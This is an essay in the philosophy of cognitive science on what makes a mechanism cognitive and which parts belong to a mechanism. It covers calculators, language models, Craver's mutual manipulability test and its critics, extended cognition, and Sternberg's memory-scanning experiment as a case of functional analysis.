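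As for computation, an engineer could build the same comparison of present and past into a robot, which suggests that the rule is medium-independent and that the cell's chemistry would be one way of following it. Someone persuaded by the analogy with digestion could reply that the bacterium's way of swimming towards food depends on these particular molecules at every step.

### A pocket calculator

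A pocket calculator is a clear case of a computing mechanism. Its function is to transform strings of digits according to rules, and one could build it out of gears. It shows why Piccinini needs more than computation to define a cognitive mechanism. On his account the calculator is not cognitive, because its digits do not guide behaviour towards anything in its environment.

Adams and Aizawa reach the same verdict for a different reason. The calculator's numerals stand for numbers only because people use them that way, so any content they have is derived. On the thin definition, however, the calculator's mechanism could count as cognitive. Psychologists treat mental arithmetic as a cognitive phenomenon. If that phenomenon is "producing correct sums", a calculator produces it too, and its mechanism is cognitive. But the calculator doesn't produce the phenomenon if it is "adding as people do",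 with typical human errors and delays. The answer therefore depends on how one describes the phenomenon, and the thin definition provides no rule for that.

Yetman's conditions are easier to meet than Piccinini's, because they allow a state to represent a feature of the system's inputs. A register inside the calculator carries information about which keys someone pressed, and the calculator uses that information to produce the right answer over an enormous range of sums. The register therefore meets Yetman's conditions for representing the calculator's input. Yetman does not claim that a system with representations must also have thoughts or understanding.

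### A language model

A large language model is an artificial neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It computes by Piccinini's definition and almost any other. It also uses language, reasons and solves problems with considerable success, and psychologists call these phenomena cognitive when people produce them. If we describe these phenomena by performance alone, the mechanism that produces them in the model is cognitive under the thin definition.

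Sceptics object that language models may produce this performance in the wrong way. Yetman reconstructs their view as holding that a language model is in effect a look-up table, which stores inputs paired with outputs and retrieves the output for a familiar input. Such a table needs no representation of what the text is about, but it can't handle new inputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, while a system that represents numbers and has a procedure for multiplying them can find the answer.

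So one test is to give a model inputs unlike those in its training. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same general type on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed only moves, not the board or the rules. At its best, the network proposed legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. They then retrained it with a quarter of the possible games missing and tested it on the full range. It still proposed legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, although it could not have stored games it had never seen.

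Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran a similar test on a language model, using colours. They gave it sixty pairs of numerical colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent when the pairs had been shuffled. The model might have memorised the standard codes from the web, so they also shifted all the pairs systematically, which made each pair wrong but preserved the relations between colours. The model then scored 36 per cent. It had apparently used the structure of the colour space, but it succeeded only about a third of the time, so other processes may also have been involved.

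A sceptic can instead propose a more flexible table that groups similar inputs together. A translation program of this sort could translate "kitty" as *chaton* even if the word had never appeared in its input, because "kitty" shares more pairs of letters with "kitten" than with "cat". Yetman answers that the groups are representations of features of the input. That may be right by the four conditions, but if grouping words by their letters is enough, showing that a model has representations does little to show that it has anything like a human grasp of what the words mean.

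Yetman leaves open whether the representations are of text or of the world, and the other definitions differ on this point. Adams and Aizawa would ask whether any of the content is underived, since the model learned from words whose meaning came from people. Piccinini holds that a representation guides behaviour towards things in the environment. This is easier to show for a model that controls a robot than for one that only continues a text.

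Yetman also accepts that success on new inputs is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it is behavioural evidence, which left psychologists guessing about operations. But researchers who study a language model have direct access to the vehicles, which psychologists lacked for most of their history. They can record any internal state, change it, and check whether the model then behaves as it should if that state has the content they attribute to it.

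## Which parts belong to a mechanism

An experimenter who can record and change a system's internal states still has to decide which of them belong to the mechanism under study. Blood flow in the brain shows why this is difficult. When someone performs a mental task, blood flow rises in the brain areas that are working hardest, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) relies on this rise to show which areas are active. Carl Craver nevertheless argued in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* that the rise is not part of the mechanism for the task, because someone who prevented it would not prevent the person from performing the task. (Cutting off the blood supply altogether would be another matter.)

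*Constitutive relevance* is the relation between a phenomenon and the parts that belong to its mechanism. A theory of it should include all of those parts and nothing else, which is difficult. Baumgartner and Casini give the example of a moving car in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*. The engine, the transmission and the wheels belong to the mechanism for the car's movement. The ashtray does not, although it is inside the car and travels with it. The air conditioning runs off the engine, so it starts and stops when the engine does, but it doesn't contribute to the movement either. If Craver is right, the extra blood is like the air conditioning in that it doesn't contribute to the phenomenon being explained.

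### Mutual manipulability

Craver based his test, *mutual manipulability*, on experiments that neuroscientists already perform. To show that what a part does is relevant to what a whole system does, it is enough to show three things:

1. The part is a part of the system.
2. In the conditions relevant to the explanation, some change to what the part does changes what the whole does.
3. In the same conditions, some change to what the whole does changes what the part does.

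For example, neuroscientists study spatial memory by putting a mouse in a pool of cloudy water, where it has to find a platform hidden under the surface. They can damage the hippocampus and see whether the mouse still finds the platform, or stimulate the hippocampus and see whether the mouse swims differently. These are "bottom-up" experiments, which test the second condition. They can also set the mouse swimming and record what the hippocampus does, which is a "top-down" experiment and tests the third. (Researchers perform similar experiments on trained neural networks.)

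Performing a task changes blood flow, but preventing that change doesn't affect the task, so blood flow fails the second condition. The heartbeat fails the third condition because completing a word from its first letters doesn't change it, although a person whose heart stopped couldn't complete the word. Craver therefore treated the heartbeat as a background condition.

Craver also wrote that a part is irrelevant if *neither* kind of manipulation works. This leaves out cases in which only one works, such as blood flow. Taken literally, his official statement doesn't classify blood flow as relevant or irrelevant, although he used the statement to exclude it. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether he was offering a full definition of constitutive relevance or only a sufficient condition for it.

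### The argument that the test is impossible

Craver used "change" to mean an *ideal intervention*, as James Woodward defines it. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y must change X and override X's other causes, as a hand pushing a barometer's needle overrides the air pressure. If it affects Y at all, it must do so only through X, and it must not vary along with any other cause of Y that bypasses X.

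The third requirement causes the trouble. Suppose we want to know whether a drug relieves pain. Giving people a pill isn't an ideal intervention on the drug in their blood, because expecting relief may also reduce their pain. The pill would then affect pain by a route that bypasses the drug.

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that every top-down experiment has this defect. Their argument has three premises:

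1. An ideal intervention on the whole with respect to a part must reach the part only through the whole.
2. The whole cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes.
3. A whole and its parts do not cause one another.

The first premise follows from Woodward's definition. Mechanists generally accept the second, that the whole *supervenes* on its parts. Most also accept the third, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. For example, David Lewis pointed out that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak the first half of it.

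Now suppose that an intervention changes both the whole and one of its parts. There are three ways in which this could happen:

- intervention → whole → part
- intervention → part → whole
- intervention → whole, and separately intervention → part

The first two involve causation between a whole and its part, which the third premise rules out. In the last, the intervention reaches the part by a route that bypasses the whole, which the first premise rules out. The second premise requires only that *some* part change, so an intervention might leave this particular part unchanged. But then it doesn't show that the whole makes a difference to the part, and the part still fails the test. Therefore, no ideal intervention on a whole can show that something is a component of its mechanism.

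Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, and the tissue collapses. The touch causes the release of potassium, and that release is part of the folding. So the touch doesn't make the cells release potassium by making the leaves fold, even though it looks like an intervention on the plant as a whole.

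If mutual manipulability is a full definition, the argument leads to the absurd conclusion that nothing is a component of anything. If it is only a sufficient condition, that conclusion doesn't follow, but the condition is still of little use because no experiment could satisfy it.

Critics have tried to avoid the problem by giving up one of the premises. Bert Leuridan drops the third and accepts that wholes and parts cause each other, which requires instantaneous causal loops. Woodward has relaxed the first, so that an intervention may also directly change whatever its target supervenes on. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that wholes and parts would then count as causes of each other, unless we add that causes must change before their effects. The relaxed definition also makes the experiments less informative. Baumgartner and Casini point out that if every top-down experiment affects both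 levels directly, the whole and the part should change together whether or not the part belongs to the mechanism.

### Between the input and the output

In 2021 Craver and two colleagues replied that the critics had misdescribed the experiments. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, treat a phenomenon as a process that starts with an input and ends with an output. Experimenters do not reach into the process as a whole. They produce its input, and the input then affects the part in the ordinary way, as an earlier event affects a later one. This is a fourth possibility, which the critics' list omits:

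intervention → input → part → output

Craver and colleagues then revised the test. In their *matched interlevel experiments* criterion, the following four conditions are jointly sufficient to establish that a part and its activity are relevant to the phenomenon:

- *Inhibition:* if an experimenter produces the input while preventing or inhibiting the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
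- *Stimulation:* if an experimenter stimulates the part's activity, the output occurs.
- *Activation:* if an experimenter produces the input and the output occurs, the part's activity occurs too.
- *Matching:* the activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the third, and its values fall within an overlapping range.

They apply this to the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. The touch is the input and the backward movement is the output. To find out whether ALML, one of the worm's touch-sensitive neurons, belongs to the mechanism, we first disable ALML, touch the head and see whether the worm still backs away normally. We then stimulate ALML with an electric current, without touching the head, and see whether the worm backs away. Finally, we touch the head and record whether ALML fires as the worm retreats.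 If the worm doesn't back away normally in the first experiment, backs away in the second, and ALML fires in the third, then the touch causes ALML to fire, the firing causes the retreat, and at least some of the touch's effect depends on the firing.

The matching condition is needed because two different activities can both be described by a word like "active". A touch might make a neuron fire in intermittent bursts, whereas an experimenter might "activate" it with a steady train of 80 pulses a second. If the worm turned in response to the steady train, this would not show that the bursts make it turn. The amount of activity can matter as well. Firing much too fast can kill ALML, but brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot make the neuron fire that fast. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how far their values must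 overlap.

The criterion concerns evidence. As for what the evidence is evidence *of*, Craver and colleagues propose that constitutive relevance is *causal betweenness*: a component lies causally between the phenomenon's input and its output. Hans Reichenbach tried in 1956 to define this idea with probabilities. Roughly, B lies between A and C if

P(C|B) > P(C|A) and P(C|A and B) = P(C|B)

The first part requires C to be more probable given B than given A. The second requires that, once we know B happened, learning that A also happened doesn't change the probability of C. Wesley Salmon objected that some results come about through steps that made them less likely. Suppose a footballer's shot goes in off the referee's head. Shots that hit referees rarely go in, so the first part fails, yet the collision clearly came between the kick and the goal. Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous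 process in which A helps to produce B and B helps to produce C, though they leave open exactly what producing is.

### Kidneys and bicycles

A part can belong to a mechanism and still fail these experiments. Both kidneys regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, but if a surgeon removes one, the other makes up for it and the concentration stays normal. The removed kidney therefore fails the inhibition experiment. The same problem might arise in the worm, because ALML has a counterpart, ALMR, that also responds to touches on the head.

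A bicycle's bottom bracket fails for a different reason. The bracket is the part of the frame that holds the spindle, the axle between the two pedal arms. Without the bracket, pedalling does not move the bicycle, so the bracket passes the inhibition experiment. But one cannot make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket, as one can by turning the spindle, and pedalling does not change the bracket. The bicycle works only because the bracket stays as it is. Craver and colleagues think every mechanism depends on stable structures of this kind.

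They conclude that their criterion is sufficient but not necessary. Researchers have other evidence, such as the order in which things happen or the fact that two neurons do not connect. This is sensible as advice about evidence, but it means a failed experiment does not show that a part is irrelevant.

### What the new criterion gives up

*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) argues that the new account abandons both aims of the old one, which were to show that constitution differs from causation and to separate components from everything else.

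On the first point, they observe that if the phenomenon is the *relation* between the input and the output, touching the worm changes the input but not the phenomenon. To change that relation, an experimenter would have to do something like rewire the worm's brain. The remaining task is to find the causes that link two events, and researchers already have well-tested methods for doing so. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* similarly argues that the new framework escapes incoherence only by reducing constitution to causal mediation.

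This objection is correct but may not matter much. The firing of ALML is both a cause of the worm's retreat and part of the process that runs from the touch to the retreat. Craver and colleagues can therefore still distinguish explaining a phenomenon by what came before it from explaining it by what goes on within it. They have to give up the idea that constitution is a kind of dependence in addition to causation, but a neuroscientist could do without that idea.

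The second point is more damaging. Blood flow fails the inhibition experiment, but so does a kidney, so the criterion gives no reason to exclude blood flow. In 2007 Craver held that a good explanation in neuroscience describes *all and only* the relevant components, but a criterion that can never exclude anything doesn't help to rule out the irrelevant ones.

Craver and colleagues might reply that causal betweenness already excludes mere by-products, since they do not lie between the input and the output. But Baumgartner and Casini find betweenness unclear. If it means only that a causal path runs from the input through the part to the output, then the activation experiment together with either of the other two would establish it, and the matching condition would have no purpose. This reading would also be too permissive. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a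 certain level causes hair to grow. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, there is a causal path from the drug to hair growth, but the drug never makes hair grow.

Betweenness could instead require that influence sometimes travel from the input through the part to the output. Baumgartner and Casini describe a system that meets all four conditions even though influence never travels this path through one of its parts. That part responds to the input only under some background conditions and affects the output only under others, and the experimenter happens to test the two under different conditions. This problem looks fixable. Craver's original test referred to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", and performing all the experiments under the same conditions would show that the part does not both respond to the input and affect the output.

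The bottom bracket is harder to count as a component. Pedalling has no effect on it, so it doesn't lie causally between pedalling and moving on either reading. If it counts because the bicycle couldn't move without it, then gravity and a moderate temperature seem to count as well. Admitting only parts of the bicycle would rule these out, but Craver and colleagues have dropped the requirement that a component be part of some larger thing, and regard this as an advantage of their account. They will have to exclude the bracket or restore the requirement. Restoring it would cause few problems for bicycles and worms, because nobody disputes where they begin and end.

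### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, *No De-Coupling*, turns the argument against Craver into a definition. If nobody can change a phenomenon without also directly changing some of its components, then perhaps that is what makes them components. On this theory, something is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to a set that meets four conditions:

- *Parthood:* what happens in the set is part of the phenomenon in space and time.
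- *Coupling:* every cause of the phenomenon among the variables under study is also a cause of at least one member of the set.
- *Minimality:* if one removed any member, the rest of the set would no longer meet the coupling condition.
- *No de-coupling:* the coupling survives however many further variables researchers add to the study.

In the car example, Baumgartner and Casini take the engine, the transmission and the wheels to form such a set. Anything that changes the car's movement also changes at least one of them. Starting the engine affects both the movement and the air conditioning, but we can leave the air conditioning out because the engine already accounts for the coupling. An accident may stop the car and bend the ashtray, but it also damages the engine, so we can leave out the ashtray too. We should be able to leave out blood flow for the same reason, as long as every cause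 of a change in task performance also changes some neural activity.

No single experiment can establish constitution on this theory. Researchers have to keep looking for a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any of the supposed components. If they find one, the set was wrong, but if they keep failing, they may infer that the members are components, because nothing else would explain the failure. Both kidneys count as relevant, though perhaps as members of different sets. The bracket does not count as relevant.

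Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* criticises several theories in this family. In one of its examples, a hammer blow stops a moving car and smashes its windscreen, and some earlier versions could not rule out the windscreen as a component. The minimality condition rules it out, but other objections still apply. Researchers can never test every possible cause, so they never get a definite answer. A purely causal model can also always reproduce the observed correlations, so there may be no further relation to discover. Finally, scientists may not reason in this way, although Baumgartner and Casini cite Şerban and Holm's *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* as evidence that their own theory fits scientific practice better than Craver's does.

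Krickel also objects to representing a phenomenon by a single variable. A nerve impulse rises at a certain rate, peaks, declines and is followed by a period in which the cell cannot readily fire again. Scientists want to know which components are responsible for which stages, but if one variable represents the whole impulse, they can learn only that a component is relevant to the impulse.

Minimality may also exclude too much. The engine drives the transmission and the transmission drives the wheels, so under normal conditions any change in the car's movement involves a change in how the wheels turn. The wheels alone would then satisfy the coupling condition, and the engine would seem as redundant as the ashtray. To avoid this result, Baumgartner and Casini need causes that change the car's movement without changing how the wheels turn, such as a patch of ice. But it would be odd if the engine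 counted as part of the mechanism only because such causes exist.

Krickel's alternative divides the phenomenon into stages. A component must be a spatial part of whatever produces the phenomenon, an earlier stage must affect it, and it must affect a later stage. In the water maze, the mouse's starting position affects what its hippocampus does, which affects when the mouse reaches the platform. The mouse's stomach normally meets neither causal condition. This account is close to causal betweenness, but it still requires parthood, and it needs only two successful interventions instead of an endless search. The bracket would not count as a component, however, because no stage of pedalling affects it.

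### Notebooks and wearable devices

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a person's mind can include things outside the body. In their best-known example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there when he wants to visit. Supporters of *extended cognition* hold that the notebook is part of the mechanism by which Otto remembers. Defenders of *embedded cognition* reply that it is a useful tool that affects a mechanism inside his head. Both sides agree that the notebook makes a difference, so the dispute is about constitutive relevance.

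Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, proposed to settle such disputes with experiments that test for mutual manipulability, rather than with arguments about what is special about the skull. Otto's notebook seems to pass this test. If someone alters the address in it, Otto goes to the wrong place, and if someone asks him where the museum is, he opens it at the right page. But Craver's first condition also requires the notebook to be part of the system. Whatever the experiments show, the notebook fails this condition if the system is defined as Otto's body and meets it if the system is defined as Otto together with his notebook.

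Passing the test may also be too easy. Krickel (2020), in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, calls this the challenge of trivial extendedness. Suppose a volunteer in a memory experiment answers by pressing a key. Jamming the key prevents the answer, and asking the question makes the key move. The key is plausibly part of the mechanism for the volunteer's behaviour in the experiment, but no one would conclude that human memory extends into keyboards. Krickel therefore also requires a cognitive component to be "behavior unspecific", which means roughly that it must matter to more than one way of showing what one remembers. The hippocampus would still matter if the volunteer answered aloud, but the key would not. This requirement excludes the key but probably not the notebook, since Otto could also use the address to direct a taxi or post a letter.

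The 2021 criterion has become popular in this debate because it sets no condition on where components are. According to Baumgartner and Casini, Smart uses it to argue that a wearable holographic device and the holograms it displays are components of the process by which a person predicts the structure of a protein. They reply that the criterion is biased towards extended cognition, because experiments can show that a device is a component but never that it isn't one. That is true, although the claim that a device is a component gains no support when the device fails the experiments.

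*Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* lists five problems that a mechanistic account has to solve, and constitutive relevance is only one of them. Another is deciding whether the phenomenon is cognitive (its *cognitive status*), because a mechanism is cognitive in the thin sense only if its phenomenon is. Clark and Chalmers proposed to judge this by imagining the same process inside the head, a test that remains controversial. Clark later described the aim as judging from behind a "veil of metabolic ignorance", so that nobody rejects a process merely because it takes place in paper instead of neurons.

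The problem of *cognitive ownership* is to explain why a process belongs to a particular person. If two chemists look at the same hologram and together predict how a protein folds, it isn't obvious whose prediction it is. The problem of *extended status* is to say what distinguishes an extended mechanism from any other. Smart starts from the idea that an extended mechanism has components on both sides of some boundary, which for people is the skin and skull. On this view, a chip under Otto's skin that stored the same addresses as his notebook wouldn't make the mechanism extended, even if he used it in exactly the same way.

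The remaining problem, *explanatory focus*, is to say whether we are explaining what the person does or what the person and the device do together. This seems to be what really divides the two sides over Otto. If the phenomenon starts when someone asks him for the address and ends when he gives it, looking it up in the notebook lies between the input and the output. If the phenomenon starts when he sees the page, the notebook supplies the input and lies outside the mechanism. The experiments would have the same results in both cases, so we can't use them to decide which phenomenon to explain.

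## Functional analysis: a separate kind of explanation or an incomplete mechanism

Tests such as mutual manipulability can only be applied to a part, such as a neuron. But cognitive psychologists have often explained mental capacities without identifying any parts. They divide a capacity into simpler ones and describe how people combine them. The philosopher Robert Cummins called this *functional analysis* and argued in 1983 that it is central to psychology.

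Weiskopf's *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* gives the example of a child who can divide because the child can copy numbers, multiply and add, and does these in the right order. These simpler capacities belong to the whole child. The analysis doesn't assign multiplying to one part of the brain and copying to another, and it would still be true if the same part did both.

One of Cummins's examples is the afterimage you see on a wall after staring at a bright light, which seems to shrink as you walk towards the wall. Cummins explains this in terms of our abilities to tell whether an object is in view, to determine its distance and the size of its image on the retina, and to work out its apparent size from the two. The afterimage stays the same size on the retina, so it looks smaller as the wall gets closer.

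Philosophers disagree about whether functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation or an unfinished mechanistic one. The answer bears on the *autonomy* of psychology, meaning whether psychologists can explain mental capacities independently of neuroscience. Both sides have used the same memory experiment to make their case.

### Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, studied how people retrieve something they have just memorised. On each trial, a participant saw one to six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The participant pulled one lever if it was on the list and another if it wasn't. The eight students whose results Sternberg reported pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials. Sternberg could learn little from so few errors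 about how they did the task, so he looked at their response times instead.

The average response time rose in an almost perfectly straight line as the list got longer. In milliseconds, with *s* for the number of digits on the list, the line was

response time = 397.2 + 37.9 × s

A list of one digit therefore took about 435 milliseconds and a list of six about 625. Sternberg concluded that the search is *serial*, meaning that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, and that each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. The other 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the list's length, such as perceiving the test digit and pulling the lever.

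Sternberg also asked whether people stop when they find a match. When the test digit isn't on the list, they have to make all *s* comparisons. When it is on the list, people who stopped at the match would need one comparison if the match came first, two if it came second, and so on, which gives an average of

(1 + 2 + … + s) / s = (s + 1) / 2

If people stopped at a match, a "yes" answer for a list of six would take an average of 3.5 comparisons instead of six. Each extra digit would add a whole comparison to a "no" answer but only half a comparison to a "yes" answer, so the line for "yes" answers should be half as steep. But for lists of two to six digits, the two slopes differed by only 3.1 milliseconds per digit, which was not statistically significant. With a single digit, people were 50 milliseconds faster to answer "yes", which made the "yes" line steeper overall, the opposite of what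 stopping at a match predicts. Sternberg inferred that the search is *exhaustive*, meaning that people go through the whole list even after they have found a match.

Sternberg pointed out that comparing a digit with the whole list, though it seems wasteful, could be faster than stopping at a match. Suppose a comparison takes 40 milliseconds, checking for a match takes 100, and people can't do both at once. With a list of four, someone who checked after every comparison would need 560 milliseconds to discover that the digit was absent, while someone who checked once after all four comparisons would need 260.

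In a second experiment, six students kept the same list for a whole block of trials. Each extra digit added 38.3 milliseconds to the response time, so practice with a particular list had not made the search faster, and the slopes for "yes" and "no" again hardly differed. The search ran at 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as people can say digits silently to themselves, so Sternberg distinguished it from the silent rehearsal that participants reported.

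Sternberg's account is a functional analysis. People can recognise a digit from the list because they can represent the test digit, compare it with each remembered digit, register whether there was a match and choose a response. Sternberg estimated the speed of the comparisons without saying where in the brain any of this happens.

### A parallel search with the same response times

People might instead compare the test digit with all the remembered digits at once. Sternberg considered this possibility and argued against one version of it. Suppose that the comparisons start together, vary in how long they take and don't affect one another, and that people respond when the slowest one ends. Longer lists will take longer, because with more comparisons it is more likely that at least one will be slow. But each extra digit will add less than the one before. If the durations follow an exponential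 distribution with mean *m*, for example, the average time until the slowest comparison ends is

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s)

The second digit adds half of *m*, but the sixth adds only a sixth of *m*. Sternberg calculated the steepest rise that any process of this sort could produce, and the students' response times rose more steeply than that.

Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that this argument rules out only parallel searches with *unlimited capacity*, in which the average time each comparison takes does not depend on how many others are running at the same time. A parallel search can also produce a straight line if its comparisons share a limited capacity.

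For example, suppose that one comparison takes 38 milliseconds with the full capacity. If *s* comparisons start together and share the capacity equally, they will all end after *s* × 38 milliseconds. Response times then rise by 38 milliseconds per digit, just as in a serial search. The slopes for "yes" and "no" are also equal, even if people respond as soon as they find a match, because the matching comparison ends at the same moment as the others. Sternberg's inference from equal slopes to an exhaustive search therefore depends on the search being serial.

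Real comparisons presumably vary in duration, but this doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that in a serial search each comparison has an exponentially distributed duration and ends at an average rate of *v*. In a parallel search, let the unfinished comparisons share the capacity, so that when *k* of them remain, each ends at a rate of *v*/*k*. The rate at which the next one ends is then

k × v/k = v

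This is the same as in the serial search. The total times for *s* comparisons have the same average, *s*/*v*, and the same distribution. Someone who knew only when the whole search ended could not tell the two searches apart, however many trials they ran.

Townsend had shown in 1971 and 1972 that serial and parallel models could mimic each other's response times in this task, and theorems published later in the 1970s extended the result to wide classes of models. A rising straight line shows that capacity is limited but doesn't show why, but a flat line can be strong evidence for parallel processing. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, add that researchers have often confused the question of serial or parallel processing with questions about capacity, when the process stops and whether the operations affect one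 another.

Better experiments can separate the models. In one method that Townsend recommends, the experimenter finds two changes to the task that each slow down a different operation, and makes them separately and together. Suppose that two operations take 200 milliseconds each and that the experimenter can slow either by 50. The total times, in milliseconds, would be:

| How the operations run | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
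|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 400 | 450 | 500 |
| Together, and the response waits for both | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| Together, and the response waits for whichever ends first | 200 | 200 | 250 |

The delays add up only when the operations run one after the other. The method also rests on the substantial assumption that researchers can find changes that each affect only one operation.

Researchers have debated Sternberg's task for decades. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that a serial, exhaustive search was still the best explanation.

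### The argument that functional analyses are sketches

If psychologists can't tell from response times how people search their memories, perhaps a functional analysis is only a first step. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, and that they become full mechanistic explanations once someone fills in the missing structure. Their argument has three premises:

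1. Psychologists explain mental capacities by functional analysis.
2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.

It follows that psychological explanations are mechanistic, though incomplete.

Most participants in the debate accept that psychologists use functional analysis, but the term covers several kinds of analysis. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* describes the three that Piccinini and Craver have in mind. A *task analysis* breaks a capacity into simpler ones, as in the example of division. A *boxology* divides the system into components identified only by what they do, such as a store of remembered faces, and is usually drawn as boxes joined by arrows. An explanation by *internal states* cites states such as beliefs and desires.

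*The Distinctness Question* argues that boxologies are the only kind of functional analysis that could be mechanism sketches. Beliefs and desires explain why someone waved at a friend on a particular occasion, not how people are able to wave. A task analysis assigns the simpler capacities to the whole person, whereas a mechanistic explanation assigns them to parts. Piccinini and Craver anticipate this objection, arguing that a simpler capacity can explain something only if particular components, or arrangements of components, have it. That is plausible in Sternberg's case, since something inside the participants must do the comparing, but an analysis that implies such components exist does not yet describe them.

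This also raises doubts about the premise that sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations. Zamecnik's diagram of protein synthesis was a sketch because it identified parts but left a gap among them, whereas Sternberg's account identifies no parts. In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis (2013) finds it odd to call something an incomplete mechanistic explanation when it lacks everything that would make it mechanistic.

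The premise that functional analyses are sketches carries most of the weight, and Piccinini and Craver defend it with a further argument. Two theories can describe different processes inside a person and still predict the same behaviour. If psychologists ask only for correct predictions, they can't tell which theory describes the person's real components. But a theory that merely predicts behaviour doesn't explain it. Functional analyses therefore explain only if they describe components, and in that case they are sketches. As Piccinini and Craver put it, task analysis is either "an elliptical form of mechanistic explanation" or no explanation at all. (Kaplan and Craver's "3M" requirement makes a similar demand of explanatory models in general.)

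### Whether behaviour can decide between analyses

Weiskopf argues that we can tell whether a theory describes what really happens even if it doesn't identify components. On Weiskopf's view, a how-possibly account becomes a how-actually account as the evidence for it grows, and psychologists can gather evidence about capacities as well as parts. If we explain a child's ability to divide in terms of an ability to multiply, we can test whether the child can multiply. We can also ask whether an analysis is detailed enough. For example, it might specify whether people rotate mental images in steps of two degrees or five.

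Cummins describes two machines that multiply correctly. One adds a number to itself repeatedly, and the other uses the method of partial products that children learn at school. The first takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, but the second does not. We can therefore tell which method a machine uses from its timing, but not from its answers. David Barrett, another critic of Piccinini and Craver, likewise argues that functional analyses can explain even when nobody knows the neurological details.

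Townsend's work partly supports both sides. Piccinini and Craver are right that a functional analysis can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about what happens inside a person, since a limited-capacity parallel search would also produce Sternberg's straight line. But Townsend's remedy was better behavioural experiments, which require no recordings from the brain. A functional analysis should therefore have to do more than predict the results of one experiment, but psychologists can test it further without identifying any parts.

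A reader of *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post in which Piccinini announced the paper, raised a related objection. Newell and Simon studied how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and the reader said their model predicted what people would do with about 90 per cent accuracy. The reader thought this success would be a striking accident if the model explained nothing. High accuracy is some evidence that a model is broadly correct, but Sternberg's straight line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in average response times without showing which kind of search produced them.

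Weiskopf also discusses psychological models that do have components, and argues that such models can be accurate and well supported even if their components don't correspond to separate parts of the brain. Two of them, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN, explain how people sort things into categories. ALCOVE stores every remembered example separately. To decide whether an animal is a cat, it compares the animal with each example, gives more weight to the features that matter most for the task, and chooses the category whose examples are most strongly activated. SUSTAIN usually combines examples into clusters, each of which records the average or typical features of its members, and compares the animal with the clusters. The two models therefore differ on what people store and how they use it.

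In a later paper on the *explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf (2020) treats mechanistic explanations as one kind of *componential causal explanation*, a class that also includes many psychological explanations. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Both sides agree that good psychological explanations describe real causes, but they disagree about whether the components must be independently identifiable physical parts. The minimal definition of a mechanism leaves open how strictly to read "parts".

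### Whether Sternberg's explanation needs more structure

Shapiro (2017), in *Mechanism or Bust*, uses Sternberg's experiment to argue that some explanations would gain nothing from added structural detail. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, explains why the example works. Sternberg asked why people took as long to answer when the test digit was on the list as when it wasn't. The answer is that they checked every digit before responding, instead of stopping at a match. Identifying the neurons involved wouldn't improve this answer.

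Rumana calls such a question *contrastive*, because it asks why one thing happened rather than another. We can explain why Socrates died rather than lived by saying that his drink contained poison, but to explain the whole event of his death, we would have to mention everything that made a difference to it. Rumana concedes Shapiro's point about contrastive questions but argues that Piccinini and Craver could still be right about whole events. If we want to explain everything about one student's response on one trial, both the operations and the parts that carried them out are relevant.

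The exchange separates two issues that Piccinini and Craver's argument conflates: what an explanation has to mention and what evidence we need to accept it. If people search memory as Sternberg thought, the equal slopes need no further explanation of the kind he was looking for. But we might still want evidence from the brain that they search this way. If neuroscientists recorded one comparison after another, their recordings would support Sternberg's answer without becoming part of it. Shapiro's example therefore shows that a functional analysis can completely answer a question, though not that psychologists can always find the answer by themselves. *A tale of two explanatory styles in cognitive psychology* (Shapiro, 2019) continues to defend functional analysis as a distinct and legitimate kind of explanation.

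### The same capacity in different systems

A capacity is *multiply realisable* if systems with different kinds of parts can have it. For example, a person and a computer can both search a list, although one uses neurons and the other transistors. Critics of Piccinini and Craver argue that a functional analysis can describe what such systems have in common, whereas a description of one system's parts applies only to that kind of system.

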